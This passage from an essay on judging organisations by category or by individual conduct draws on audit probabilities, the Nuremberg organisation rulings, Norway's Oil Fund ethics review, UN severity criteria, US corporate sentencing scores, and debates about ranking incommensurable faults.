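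|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8.7% | 77.4% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 29.6% |

The label still matters after the audit. Among firms that pass, those from the worse category are about seven times as likely to be abusers as those from the better one. But the audit matters more, since a firm from the better category that fails is over three times as likely to be an abuser as a firm from the worse category that passes.

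Odds make the comparison exact. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, can be written as:

odds after the audit = odds before the audit × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of an audit result is the rate at which abusers get it divided by the rate at which other firms do. It is 0.8 / 0.1, or 8, for a flag and 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22, for a clean audit. For the same starting odds, the odds of abuse are therefore 36 times as high after a flag as after a clean audit. Moving from the better category to the worse one changes the starting odds from 1:19 to 3:7, which multiplies them by about 8.

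This result depends on a good audit. Suppose the auditors announce their visits and catch only 30 per cent of abusers, while still flagging 10 per cent of other firms. A firm that passes the audit in the worse category then has a 25 per cent chance of being an abuser, while a flagged firm in the better category has a 14 per cent chance. The label is then a better guide for the buyer than the audit. Before a hospital trusts a supplier's certificate over its industry's bad reputation, it should find out what share of abusers the certifier catches.

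A second clean audit would reduce the 8.7 per cent to about 2 per cent, but only if the two audits' errors are independent. If abusers pass by keeping a second set of books, they will probably pass again.

Buyers rarely know the rate for a category, and a few famous scandals can make it seem much higher than it is. Every firm also belongs to many categories, which may have different rates. Firm A, for example, is part of an arms group, a glove manufacturer and an employer in a particular country. A narrower category is usually more informative, unless it contains too few firms to give a reliable rate.

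An accurate rate of abusers in a category can be a reason to choose one supplier over another, but not to blame a supplier. If two suppliers offer the same gloves at the same price and both pass the audit, the hospital has a good reason to prefer the one from the category with the lower rate of abusers. It has no reason to blame the other supplier, which has probably done nothing wrong, because blame depends on what a firm did and not on what others in its category did.

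### Why ignore the details on purpose?

A bright-line rule, such as "Buy nothing from arms companies", judges an organisation by its category, without weighing the individual case. Anyone who adopts this rule knows it will sometimes exclude a company that makes stretchers, so they need a reason to accept such mistakes.

The most obvious reason to judge by a label is that it takes less work. Louis Kaplow, an economist and lawyer, argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that precise rules take more work to draw up than general standards but less to apply, and so make sense for questions that come up often. An investor with thousands of holdings can look up which companies sell tobacco much more easily than judge how each company treats its workers.

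Rules based on labels are also predictable. A firm that knows a fund excludes all tobacco companies can decide whether to sell its cigarette business, while a firm facing a rule against "unacceptable conduct" has to guess what the rule covers.

I think the strongest reason for a fixed rule is that people are bad at judging exceptions they would benefit from. A purchasing officer who may deal with an arms company "if its products are mainly defensive" will tend to find them defensive when the price is low. A fixed rule also guards against the gradual slide that Arendt described, as Margalit's ban on rotten compromises is meant to do.

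Finally, an investor can use a rule to express a norm in public. A pension fund that excludes every maker of landmines declares that nobody should make them, and other investors can copy the rule without repeating the research. A list of companies that failed individual assessments is harder to copy, and people can more easily read it as a set of disputes with particular managers.

However, judging by a label sometimes gives the wrong verdict. Frederick Schauer, a legal philosopher, illustrated this in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) with a restaurant that bans dogs to protect its customers from disturbance. The ban keeps out quiet dogs and does nothing about rowdy people. A ban on arms companies similarly excludes harmless ones and lets Firm B through.

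The audit figures help to show when banning a whole category is worth the wrongful exclusions. If a fund bans all 1,000 firms in the category with 30 per cent abusers, it excludes 700 firms that did nothing wrong and admits no abusers. If it relies on the good audit instead, it wrongly excludes only 70 firms but admits 60 abusers. The ban therefore keeps out 60 more abusers but wrongly excludes 630 more firms. Leaving aside the cost of the audits, the ban is better only if admitting an abuser is more than 10.5 times as bad as wrongly excluding a firm. In the category with 5 per cent abusers, it would have to be more than 85.5 times as bad.

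The harm from wrongly excluding an organisation depends on how many alternatives the chooser has. A fund that owns thousands of companies loses little by dropping one, but a hospital with three suppliers loses a third of its options. A ban that is sensible for the fund can therefore be reckless for the hospital.

As a compromise, the hospital could use the label to decide who has to prove what. It could refuse arms groups unless they pass an independent audit, and accept other firms unless it finds something against them. This would focus its checks where the risk is highest, and a harmless firm with a bad label could still be accepted.

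### Criminal organisations at Nuremberg

The International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg had to decide how far belonging to an organisation could make someone guilty. The Allies feared that there were too many Nazi offenders to prove every crime separately. In 1944 Murray Bernays, a lawyer in the American War Department, proposed that a court should first convict the organisations. The tribunal's Charter adopted a version of this in 1945, allowing the judges to declare an organisation criminal while trying one of its members. National courts could then prosecute other members for belonging to it, and those defendants could not dispute that the organisation was criminal.

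In their 1946 judgment, the Nuremberg judges called declaring an organisation criminal a far-reaching and novel procedure that could cause great injustice without proper safeguards. The organisation had to be a group with a common purpose, formed or used in connection with the crimes in the Charter. The judges wrote that "membership alone is not enough", and excluded members who did not know of the organisation's criminal purposes or acts, as well as those drafted by the state, unless they had taken part in the crimes themselves. They also excluded anyone who had left before the war began on 1 September 1939, because their findings concerned crimes connected with the war.

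The prosecutors had asked for declarations against six organisations and obtained three.

| Organisation | Declared criminal? | Limits or reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership Corps of the Nazi Party | Yes | Covered leaders down to the local group and the heads of some staff offices, but not the leaders of cells and blocks |
| Gestapo and SD (secret police and party intelligence service) | Yes | Did not cover Gestapo clerks, typists or cleaners |
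| SS | Yes | Did not cover men drafted without any choice who had committed no crimes |
| SA (the party's brown-shirted stormtroopers) | No | Lost its importance after the purge of 1934, and members in general neither joined in the later crimes nor knew of them |
| Reich Cabinet | No | Did not act as a group after 1937, and was small enough to try its members one by one |
| General Staff and High Command | No | About 130 senior officers who did not form an organisation |

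The judges had different reasons for refusing. Some SA units did commit war crimes, but the judges thought members generally had not, so being an "SA man" was poor evidence of guilt. For the Cabinet, part of the reason was that the court could easily examine each member, and a court that can do that doesn't need to judge them as a class.

The judges did not declare the generals a criminal organisation because the generals did not fit the legal category, but they were careful not to let this look like an acquittal. They called the officers a disgrace to the profession of arms, held them largely responsible for the suffering of millions, and said the guilty ones should stand trial individually. The Soviet judge, Iona Nikitchenko, dissented and would have declared both the General Staff and the Cabinet criminal.

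The tribunal also worried about how later courts would use the label. Allied law allowed any sentence for membership, including death, so the judges recommended that no sentence exceed those in the American zone's law on denazification, the wider purge of former Nazis from public life.

This was about as careful as a judgment by category can be. The judges heard evidence about each organisation before labelling it, and they made a member's guilt depend on what that person knew and chose. Someone who refuses to hire a former employee of a disgraced company usually hasn't heard the evidence about the company or considered what that employee knew and chose. But a court that can imprison people needs stronger safeguards than a hospital buying gloves, because a supplier that loses an order over a label has a much smaller complaint than a clerk imprisoned for somebody else's crimes.

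### Product bans and conduct cases in Norway

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, usually called the Oil Fund, invests the state's petroleum wealth abroad. It holds shares in more than 7,000 companies in nearly 70 countries, according to the Norwegian School of Economics article *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). Euronews' *Norway may open €2 trillion wealth fund to nuclear weapons makers* (2026) describes the fund as the world's largest sovereign wealth fund.

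For two decades the fund combined bright-line rules with individual judgement. Its product rules exclude companies for what they make, such as key parts of nuclear weapons. Its conduct rules concern what companies do. The grounds listed in the Norwegian government's instructions to a later review committee include severe environmental damage, corruption, and selling weapons to states that use them to seriously and systematically break the laws of war. An independent Council on Ethics investigated companies and recommended excluding them or placing them under observation. The board of Norges Bank, the central bank that manages the fund, then had to consider whether using its influence as a shareholder would work better before it made a decision.

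The fund's two climate rules, both from 2016, show how differently a precise rule and a vague one can work. As Tveitdal explains in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (2026), the coal rule allows the fund to exclude companies that mine more than 20 million tonnes of coal a year or have more than 10,000 megawatts of coal power. The emissions rule covers "unacceptably high" greenhouse gas emissions and sets no threshold. The fund has excluded over 70 companies under the coal rule and four under the emissions rule. This fits the view that clear rules are easier to act on but doesn't prove it, because the two rules may cover very different numbers of companies. It also doesn't show that the fund excluded the right companies under the coal rule. A company that mines 21 million tonnes a year can get below the threshold by selling a small mine, and the buyer can keep mining the same coal.

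In 2025, during the war in Gaza, Norway's parliament considered barring the country's wealth fund from investing in any company involved in Gaza and the West Bank. The Algemeiner's *Norway Said to Reject Calls for Blanket Ban by Wealth Fund* (2025) reported that parliament's finance committee had rejected this blanket ban but wanted to keep the ban on companies that make components for nuclear weapons, such as Lockheed Martin, Boeing and Airbus. Companies with links to the occupied territories would therefore still be assessed individually.

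One of those assessments led to a diplomatic dispute. In August 2025 the newspaper *Aftenposten* revealed that the fund had invested in a company that maintained warplanes used in Gaza, and the fund's investments became a major election issue. On 25 August, according to Wergeland and Lydersen's *Ny rapport om oljefond-etikk* (2026), the fund announced that it was dropping five Israeli companies and the American manufacturer Caterpillar, whose bulldozers Israeli forces had used to demolish homes in Gaza. The Council on Ethics had concluded that the Israeli authorities were using the machines for widespread unlawful destruction of Palestinian property, and that Caterpillar had done nothing to prevent it.

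Caterpillar could not sensibly have been excluded by a label alone. It makes construction machinery, and a rule broad enough to cover it would have excluded every other manufacturer of diggers too. The case against it depended on who was using its machines, what they were doing with them, and how the company had responded.

But a decision about one company is also easier to see as a political act. The American State Department said it was "very troubled". The Norwegian government's white paper *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026) later warned that people might see the fund as an expression of Norwegian foreign policy. Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister and former head of NATO, told the Reuters reporter Fouche that selling shares was not the only difficulty, because "one must publish a reason". An exclusion expresses a norm because the reason is published, but publishing it also causes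 offence.

### The pause

On 23 October 2025 Stoltenberg announced a review of the ethical rules, and on 4 November parliament voted to suspend much of the Council's work during the review. ICAN Norge's *Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer?*, a timeline by anti-nuclear campaigners, records that the governing Labour Party introduced the proposal in the chamber on the day of the vote, without the usual committee stage. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Sterke reaksjoner på foreslåtte etiske endringer i oljefondet* (2026) reports that the Conservatives, the Progress Party, the Christian Democrats and the Centre Party voted for it, and that the leader of the Socialist Left, one of Labour's partners, called it a betrayal.

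Interim guidelines took effect on 7 November. Companies that the fund had already excluded stayed out, but Chief Investment Officer's *Norway Pension Giant's 'Ethical' Investment Policy Placed on Hold by Parliament* reported that for almost a year the fund would be unable to exclude any more companies or put any more under observation. In its reply to United Nations experts, *UN Working Group on the issue of human rights and transnational corporations*, the Norwegian government said that the Council would continue to look for companies that broke the guidelines. The experts were not satisfied, and the trade union confederation LO's *Etisk forvaltning av oljefondet* (2026) reports their view that removing the option to divest from companies that violate international norms is incompatible with the UN's principles on business and human rights. Cecilie Hellestveit resigned from the Council.

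The government had a financial reason for the pause as well as a diplomatic one. The fund aims to follow the world's stock markets closely, and according to the committee's instructions, this becomes harder if it can't own the largest companies. That is a legitimate concern for a pension fund. Bright-line rules are also meant to help in exactly this situation, because the people deciding whether a very large company had behaved unacceptably would know how much an exclusion might cost.

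### A new line for nuclear weapons

The government's nine-member review committee, chaired by former central bank governor Svein Gjedrem, delivered its report, *Responsible Financial Management* (NOU 2026: 11), on 15 October 2026.

Its most debated proposal concerns nuclear weapons. As NHH explains, the fund would still exclude companies that produce them, unless they come from a country that is both a recognised nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and an ally of Norway. Only the United States, Britain and France meet both conditions. Russian and Chinese producers would remain excluded because their countries are not allies of Norway, as would Indian and Pakistani producers, whose countries are not recognised nuclear-weapon states under the treaty.

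This would replace one fixed rule with another rather than with an assessment of each company, since an American missile maker with an appalling record would pass the new nuclear test and an exemplary Indian one would not. The committee's press release, quoted in Teknisk Ukeblad, says that NATO's nuclear umbrella has become more important and that the readmitted companies make weapons "we need for our own protection". Critics will see this exception as self-serving. The benefit to those making it is a reason to examine their argument more closely, but not by itself a reason to reject it.

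Gjedrem argued that Norway's security justifies the weapons themselves. ICAN's *Norwegian review recommends opening wealth fund to nuclear weapons producers* quotes him as saying the committee believed that "it is ethical to produce nuclear weapons", as long as this happens within the treaty. If he is right, the old ban is something like the noncentral mistake, because it applies a verdict that fits the bombing of a city to companies whose products help prevent a war.

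ICAN, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, disputes the premise. In its submission to the committee, ICAN (2026) argued that the weapons are fundamentally incompatible with humanitarian law because using them would have catastrophic and indiscriminate effects. On this view, "producer of nuclear weapons" is like "slave trader" in that the label describes the wrong itself, whichever government is the customer. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether building a weapon to deter is wrong when using it would be, rather than about whether to judge by labels. Further research into the companies won't settle that disagreement.

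Stoltenberg relied more on consistency. He called it a paradox that Norway belongs to an alliance that depends on nuclear weapons while its fund can't invest in the companies that make them, as News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026) reported. Hans Andreas Limi of the Progress Party added that Norway buys military equipment from some of the same companies. This shows a tension, but not which policy should change. Norway could also remove the tension by joining the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, as ICAN Norge wants. The two policies may not even conflict, since a country can accept that it needs a weapon and still not want to profit from it.

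Grete Herlofson, secretary general of the Norwegian Red Cross, objected that investing would signal to the whole world that these weapons are acceptable. This objection is stronger against lifting a ban than it would have been against never imposing one. People don't read much into an ordinary fund's shares in Boeing, but they would notice if the Oil Fund bought them back after publicly refusing to own them. Reuters noted that other investors might follow any change in the fund's rules. A bright-line rule that expresses a norm is therefore hard to correct, even if it was a mistake.

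The existing ban is also less clear-cut than either side suggests. A warhead has many parts, some with civilian uses, so someone had to decide which components count. That took the same kind of judgement the ban was supposed to avoid. ICAN says the guidelines exclude many, but not all, of the companies it counts as producers, and in June 2026 a minority on parliament's finance committee said the fund still held seven companies linked to nuclear weapons production.

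### Engagement before exclusion

If the Council finds a serious risk of misconduct, the committee wants Norges Bank normally to start by using its influence as a shareholder, and to exclude the company only if this fails. The old rules already required the bank to consider using this influence, but the committee would make it the default first step. The Council would remain independent and keep assessing risks, but would no longer recommend what to do about them.

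Shareholder engagement suits wrongs that a company can stop without giving up its main business. Caterpillar could refuse to supply customers who use its machines unlawfully, and a large shareholder might persuade it to. But a shareholder can't expect to persuade a company that mainly makes warheads to stop, which is one reason to have product bans as well. Engagement can also go on for years while the abuse continues, and the people who conduct it have an interest in believing that it is working, so a deadline would help.

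The new division of labour makes this worry more serious. Norges Bank, whose main task is to earn a return, would choose the remedy without a public recommendation from the Council to accept or reject. The committee would also let financial considerations outweigh ethical ones in some cases. Tveitdal reports a warning from the Nordic Center for Sustainable Finance that this would weaken the climate rules in practice. Hellestveit defended the open system as a great success over twenty years. The committee kept one important safeguard by having the fund continue to publish which companies it excludes and why. Outsiders could check those exclusions, but they would learn less about the companies the bank decided to keep.

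Oda Indgaard of the Greens called the nuclear proposal "completely crazy", and the leader of Labour's own youth wing also attacked it, but the Progress Party welcomed it. Henrik Asheim, the Conservatives' deputy leader, agreed with Stoltenberg about the paradox, and his party called the report a good starting point.

The government has not adopted any of the proposals. Stoltenberg declined to take a position on them when he received the report, and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre said the government would form its view after a public consultation. The government will then send parliament a white paper. When the review began, Reuters reported that parliament was due to vote in June 2027. The interim guidelines apply until a new framework replaces them. If another manufacturer's machines were used in unlawful demolitions before then, the fund could raise the matter with the company but could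 not exclude it for its conduct.

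## Can organisations with different kinds of faults be ranked at all?

Anyone who judges organisations by their conduct, as Norway's Council on Ethics did with Caterpillar, has to know which facts make one's conduct worse than another's. The United Nations has published a short list of such facts for harm to human rights, and American judges use a longer one when fining organisations convicted of crimes. Both lists work best when the organisations have similar faults, and are less help to a hospital comparing a firm that mistreats workers with one that sells weapons.

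### How severe is the harm?

The UN's list is part of the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which John Ruggie drew up and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, which are not legally binding, companies should judge how severe a harm is by its "scale, scope and irremediable character".

The United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), a guide to the principles, defines scale as how grave the harm is and scope as how many people it affects or will affect. A harm is irremediable to the extent that nobody can restore the victims to a position at least as good as their position before it. Compensation counts as a remedy only as far as it does this.

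Firm B's confiscation of passports was grave because it took away the workers' power to leave, and it affected 400 people. The firm can remedy only part of the harm. It can return a passport and repay a recruitment fee, but it can't give a worker back a year of freedom or the chance to attend a parent's funeral.

A harm can be severe on one of these grounds alone. An explosion that kills two people is severe even though its scope is small. Delay can make a harm harder to remedy. If a company unfairly dismisses its workers and takes two years to offer them their jobs back, many will have moved away to find other work.

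Ordinary risk assessment combines the severity of a potential harm with its probability. The UN guide gives severity more weight, and a company may not put off dealing with a severe risk just because it is unlikely. The guide also says that human rights have no equivalent of carbon offsets, so a company cannot cancel a harm by doing good elsewhere. A firm that poisons a village's well, for example, still has to answer for it even if it builds the village a clinic.

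Ruggie designed the test to help a company decide which of its own harms to deal with first. The commentary on the principles therefore calls severity "not an absolute concept" but one relative to the other harms the company has found. Using the test to compare companies goes beyond this purpose, but it seems reasonable, because the gravity of an injury and the number of people injured don't depend on which company is responsible.

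The test has two limits as a way of ranking organisations. It measures harm, so it doesn't show how wrong the conduct was or how much blame anyone deserves. It also has no formula for combining the three factors. If one factory keeps 400 workers' passports for a year and three workers at another each lose a hand to a faulty machine, the first harm has the greater scope and the second is harder to remedy. The UN recognises no hierarchy among human rights, so it can't settle the comparison by saying which right matters more.

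### Causing, contributing and being linked

Two companies can be involved in equally severe harms in very different ways. The Guiding Principles distinguish three kinds of involvement, which carry different responsibilities.

| Involvement | Example from the UN guide | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Causing | A restaurant routinely discriminates against customers by race | Stop, and remedy the harm |
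| Contributing | A buyer changes an order at the last minute but not the deadline or price, which pushes the supplier to break labour standards | Stop contributing, help to remedy the harm, and use its influence to reduce what remains |
| Being linked | A clothing retailer's supplier breaks its contract by giving embroidery to children working at home | Use its influence to prevent or reduce the harm |

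Firm B caused the harm to its workers. A hospital that doubles its order and demands delivery within a week at the old price may contribute to the next abuse. If the hospital places ordinary orders on fair terms, it is probably only linked to the harm, and under the UN guide responsibility for the harm itself then lies with the firm. Lepora and Goodin set a lower threshold for complicity and would probably count a hospital that knew about the passports as a minor contributor.

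A ranking has to account for both how severe a wrong is and how involved the organisation was in it, as Lepora and Goodin's formula for blame does. If it used severity alone, a retailer whose supplier secretly employed children could rank as worse than a factory owner who cheated adults of their wages.

### How American judges score organisations

Federal judges in the United States have used a points system when sentencing organisations since 1991. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025), chapter 8 of its guidelines manual, sets out the rules, which apply to companies, charities, unions and governments.

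Where practicable, the judge must order the organisation to remedy the harm, and the cost of doing so doesn't count as punishment. If the organisation operated mainly for a criminal purpose or by criminal means, the judge sets a fine large enough to take all its net assets, subject to any legal maximum. One of the Commission's examples is a hazardous waste business that had no lawful way of disposing of the waste. Such a firm, like a slave trader, can be judged just by the kind of business it is.

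For other organisations, the judge starts with a base fine, which measures the seriousness of the offence. This is the largest of three amounts:

1. the figure that the guidelines attach to the "offense level", a number that depends on the crime and its circumstances
2. the money the organisation gained
3. the money it caused others to lose, so far as it did this intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.

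The Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) raised the figures to account for inflation. For offences committed from 1 November 2026, they range from $10,000 at level 6 or below to $200 million at level 38 or above.

The judge then works out a culpability score, which starts at 5 points and changes as follows.

| Fact about the organisation | Points |
|---|---|
| Senior managers took part in the offence, condoned it or were wilfully ignorant of it, or staff with substantial authority tolerated it throughout the organisation | +3 with at least 200 employees, +4 with 1,000, +5 with 5,000 |
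| Someone with substantial authority was involved in one of these ways, and no larger addition applies | +1 with at least 10 employees, +2 with 50 |
| A court or regulator had already found similar misconduct | +1 if less than 10 years earlier, +2 if less than 5 |
| The offence broke a court order or a condition of probation | +1 or +2 |
| The organisation obstructed justice | +3 |
| It had an effective compliance and ethics programme | −3 |
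| It promptly reported itself, cooperated fully and accepted responsibility | −5 |
| It cooperated fully and accepted responsibility, but did not report itself in time | −2 |
| It only accepted responsibility | −1 |

The Commission defines these facts quite precisely. A manager condones an offence by knowing about it and not taking reasonable steps to stop it. A manager is wilfully ignorant if a reasonable person would have investigated and the manager did not. An organisation usually gets no credit for its compliance programme if senior managers were involved in the offence or if it unreasonably delayed reporting it. Past misconduct counts against an organisation if it has at least one earlier criminal conviction or at least two civil or administrative findings.

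The score determines two multipliers, which give the lowest and highest fines in the recommended range. For a score *s* from 1 to 10:

lowest fine = base fine × 0.2*s*

highest fine = base fine × 0.4*s*

Scores above 10 have the same multipliers as a score of 10, which are 2 and 4. Scores of 0 or less have multipliers of 0.05 and 0.2.

Suppose two glove makers, Alder and Birch, each have 1,200 employees and commit the same fraud by selling untested gloves as tested. The offence level is 24, which gives each company a base fine of $5 million, more than the gain or loss from its fraud. At Alder, the sales director ran the fraud, a court had convicted the company of a similar one three years earlier, and managers shredded the records when investigators arrived. At Birch, a laboratory technician faked the tests alone. Birch's compliance staff found out, and the company reported itself at once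 and cooperated fully.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 5 | 5 |
| Senior involvement | +4 | 0 |
| Earlier conviction | +2 | 0 |
| Obstruction | +3 | 0 |
| Compliance programme | 0 | −3 |
| Reporting and cooperation | 0 | −5 |
| Culpability score | 14 | −3 |
| Recommended fine | $10 million to $20 million | $250,000 to $1 million |

The lowest fine in Alder's range is 40 times the lowest in Birch's, although both companies sold the same gloves. The judge chooses a fine within the company's range, adds any profit that the company hasn't paid back, and checks the result against the general law on sentencing. A statute may also set a lower maximum.

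This system keeps seriousness and blame separate until the last step, as a hospital comparing suppliers should. It also limits guilt by association. If part of a company has its own management and accounts and a high degree of autonomy, only that part's record counts as its history of misconduct. So if Firm A's glove business met this description, an earlier conviction of the group's missile division would not add to its score. But a business keeps its record even if it reorganises under a new name.

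The score is less useful for judging only how blameworthy a company was, because the Commission gives credit for reporting an offence partly to encourage other companies to do the same. Suppose the directors of a company with 5,000 employees run a fraud and then report it. The company scores 5 + 5 − 5, or 5. A company whose junior staff committed the same fraud without its managers' knowledge also scores 5 if it earns no credit for compliance or cooperation. Few people would consider the two companies equally blameworthy for the fraud itself.

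### What the points leave out

Judges can use this system only after a conviction, so it does not cover conduct that is wrong but legal. Its formula for fines applies only to certain crimes, such as fraud, bribery, price-fixing and tax offences. It does not apply to environmental crimes or forced labour, so a judge could not use it to fine Firm B for holding workers captive. Judges set fines for such crimes under the general law on sentencing. The U.S. Sentencing Commission reports that judges applied the formula in only 32.7 per cent of the 110 cases against organisations in the 2025 fiscal year.

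The formula also handles money better than injury. The offence level often takes deaths and injuries into account, but if the base fine comes from the money gained or lost, those harms may affect only where the fine falls within the range. The same goes for the vulnerability of the victims. Until November 2025, other provisions let judges go outside the range when an offence had risked lives or threatened the environment. The Commission deleted them when it abolished such departures throughout the guidelines, though judges can still consider these risks under the general law.

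The system shows that people can grade organisations by specific facts using rules they publish in advance, but not that the grades are correct. No moral theory implies that obstructing justice is worth exactly three points, or that a given bribe and a given fraud belong at the same offence level. The Commission had the authority to choose these figures, and courts need some figure to set a fine. But nobody has the authority to decide for every hospital, investor and voter how to weigh captive workers against artillery shells.

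### Faults that don't match

Suppose the hospital learns that Firm A's parent group sells shells to a government that has fired them at towns. The hospital scores how serious each firm's labour harm and weapons involvement are from 0 to 10, based on the severity of the harm and the firm's part in it. It also considers two new suppliers, Firms D and E. Firm C gets no scores because it publishes nothing.

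| Firm | Labour harm | Weapons involvement |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 0 |
| D | 7 | 8 |
| E | 5 | 6 |

One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Firm D has a worse record than A, B and E on both labour and weapons, so all three dominate it. The hospital can rank D last without deciding how labour harm compares with weapons involvement.

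Dominance is less common when firms are compared on more kinds of fault. If firms' scores on different faults were independent and never tied, the chance that one of two firms dominated the other would be 1 in 2 with two kinds of fault, 1 in 16 with five and 1 in 512 with ten. The chance is probably higher in practice, because a badly run firm tends to have several faults at once. But dominance is still unlikely to settle many comparisons for a buyer who checks ten kinds of fault.

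Neither A nor B dominates the other, and their faults may be incommensurable, meaning they share no common measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes that philosophers use the word in different ways. Some mean only that nobody can say by how much one thing is better than another. A ranking is still possible in that case, because it doesn't need numerical scores. Others mean that neither thing is better and the two aren't equally good, which would leave a gap in the ranking.

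The usual argument that such gaps exist is the small-improvement argument. Joseph Raz used the example of a person choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly better legal career would beat the musical one, but it doesn't seem to. For the two glove suppliers, the argument goes like this:

1. Neither Firm A nor Firm B is worse than the other overall.
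2. Imagine a firm called B+, which is exactly like B except that it returned one worker's passport a day earlier. B+ is slightly better than B.
3. B+ is not better than A.
4. If A and B were equally bad, B+ would have to be better than A.
5. Therefore, A and B are not equally bad, and neither is worse.

The argument works only if the judgements in steps 1 and 3 are correct, and they could be wrong. Perhaps one firm is worse and nobody has worked out which. On this view, the ranking is complete, but people don't know all of it.

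Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, raises the different problem that "better" and "worse" may be vague, as "bald" is. In borderline cases, it would be neither true nor false that Firm A is worse than Firm B. Espinoza points out that the small-improvement argument doesn't show whether a case involves such vagueness or a real failure of comparison.

Ruth Chang accepts that sometimes neither of two options is better and they aren't equally good, but thinks people can still compare them. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she calls such options "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. Her main example is whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, but she also mentions pairs of moral requirements, such as keeping promises and not causing unnecessary pain.

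Chang's argument for parity starts with a sculptor so bad that Mozart is clearly more creative. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, ending with Michelangelo. Chang thinks that if Mozart can be compared with one sculptor in the series, he can also be compared with the next, because the improvement is so small. So if Mozart is comparable with the terrible sculptor, he must also be comparable with Michelangelo. Since Mozart is neither more creative than Michelangelo, nor less creative, nor equally creative, a fourth relation must hold between them, which Chang calls parity.

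Chang's reasoning looks a lot like the ancient puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, but if you keep removing grains, you end up with no heap. *Heaps and Chains* (Elson, 2014) argues that Chang's reasoning goes wrong in the same way because "comparable with" is itself vague. Chang anticipated a worry about vagueness, but Elson thinks her defence covers only one of the two ways vagueness could undermine the argument. This objection is serious, but it shows only that the argument fails, not that nothing is ever on a par.

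The dispute makes some practical difference. If the hospital merely doesn't know which firm is worse, more thought or investigation might settle the question. If the firms are on a par, or "worse" is vague, even complete information wouldn't help, and the hospital should stop paying investigators. Chang also thinks people can justify a choice only between options they can compare. Hsieh (2007) argues in *Is incomparability a problem for anyone?* that a choice can be justified even between incomparable options. If Hsieh is right, the hospital can choose responsibly between A and B without first settling which account of their relation is correct.

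### What the weights decide

Many people would rank organisations with different faults by giving each kind of fault a weight and adding up the weighted scores. Let *w* be the weight on labour harm, between 0 and 1, so that weapons involvement gets 1 − *w*. Higher totals are worse.

Firm A's total = 1 × *w* + 7 × (1 − *w*) = 7 − 6*w*

Firm B's total = 6 × *w* + 0 × (1 − *w*) = 6*w*

The totals are equal when 7 − 6*w* = 6*w*, which gives *w* = 7/12, or about 0.58. A is worse below this weight. B is worse only above it, when a point of labour harm matters more than 1.4 times as much as a point of weapons involvement. The same method gives totals of 8 − *w* for D and 6 − *w* for E.

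| Weight on labour | Firm A | Firm B | Firm D | Firm E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 0.6 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| 0.3 | 5.2 | 1.8 | 7.7 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 5.1 |

Even a seemingly neutral *w* of 0.5 assumes that one point of labour harm is exactly as bad as one point of weapons involvement, which is the question in dispute. If the hospital had scored weapons from 0 to 20 and given Firm A 14, the ranking would flip at about 0.74 instead of 0.58, though neither firm had changed.

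The order of A and B therefore depends on the weights, but some other results do not. Firm D is the worst at every weight. Firm E is never the least bad, although neither A nor B dominates it. E's total is always at least 5, while the lower of A's and B's totals is never more than 3.5. So whatever weights the hospital chooses, at least one of A and B is a better option than E.

The case against D is stronger than the case against E. D stays last however the hospital spaces out its scores, as long as the firms keep the same order on each fault. E's position depends on the gaps between scores. If a 6 for labour harm were much worse than a 5, and a 7 for weapons involvement much worse than a 6, E could be the best of the four. Before dropping E, the hospital should check that it trusts the sizes of those gaps as well as the order of the scores.

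### Are such rankings arbitrary?

A sceptic will say the example proves that such rankings are arbitrary, because whoever chooses the weights decides which firm looks worse, and nothing about the firms makes one set of weights correct. A pacifist will judge Firm A worse and a trade unionist Firm B, and each will present a personal priority as a finding about the companies. Commercial rating agencies often disagree about the same company, which may seem to confirm this.

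This is a good objection to a published list that puts A one place above B without mentioning the weights. But the sceptic goes too far in concluding that every ranking is arbitrary, because only some comparisons depend on the weights. The pacifist and the trade unionist agree that Firm D is worse than both A and B, and they would still agree if they exchanged weights.

A partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked, avoids this problem. The hospital can count one firm as worse than another only if it is worse under every reasonable set of weights. This fits Wlodek Rabinowicz's account of value, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. On his account, one thing is better than another if reason *requires* people to prefer it, and two things are on a par if reason *permits* people to prefer either. A reasonable person may prefer A to B or B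 to A, but must prefer both to D.

The sceptic can reply that deciding which weights are "reasonable" involves the same arbitrary choice. This is partly right, because the range of weights affects how many pairs the hospital can rank. Suppose its ethics committee agrees that a point of labour harm matters at least half as much as a point of weapons involvement, but no more than the same amount. Then *w* lies between 1/3 and 1/2, and A is worse than B for every weight in that range. If the committee instead thinks labour matters between one and two times as much, *w* lies between 1/2 and 2/3, and A and B are unranked. But the committee can rank D last without agreeing on a range, since D is last whatever the weights.

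People can also narrow the range by comparing particular harms instead of whole categories. "Labour" and "weapons" seem impossible to compare partly because each covers everything from trivial faults to atrocities. Suppose the shells killed 60 people, while Firm B's workers lost a year of freedom but all went home unhurt. Many people with no view about labour and weapons in general would judge the deaths worse. The ranking would still depend on how much a supplier's smaller part in a wrong should count, because Firm A's group supplied shells that someone else fired, while Firm B took the passports itself. But that question is narrower than the one about categories, and if Hurka is right that people have rough measures of how strong different duties are, they should sometimes be able to answer it.

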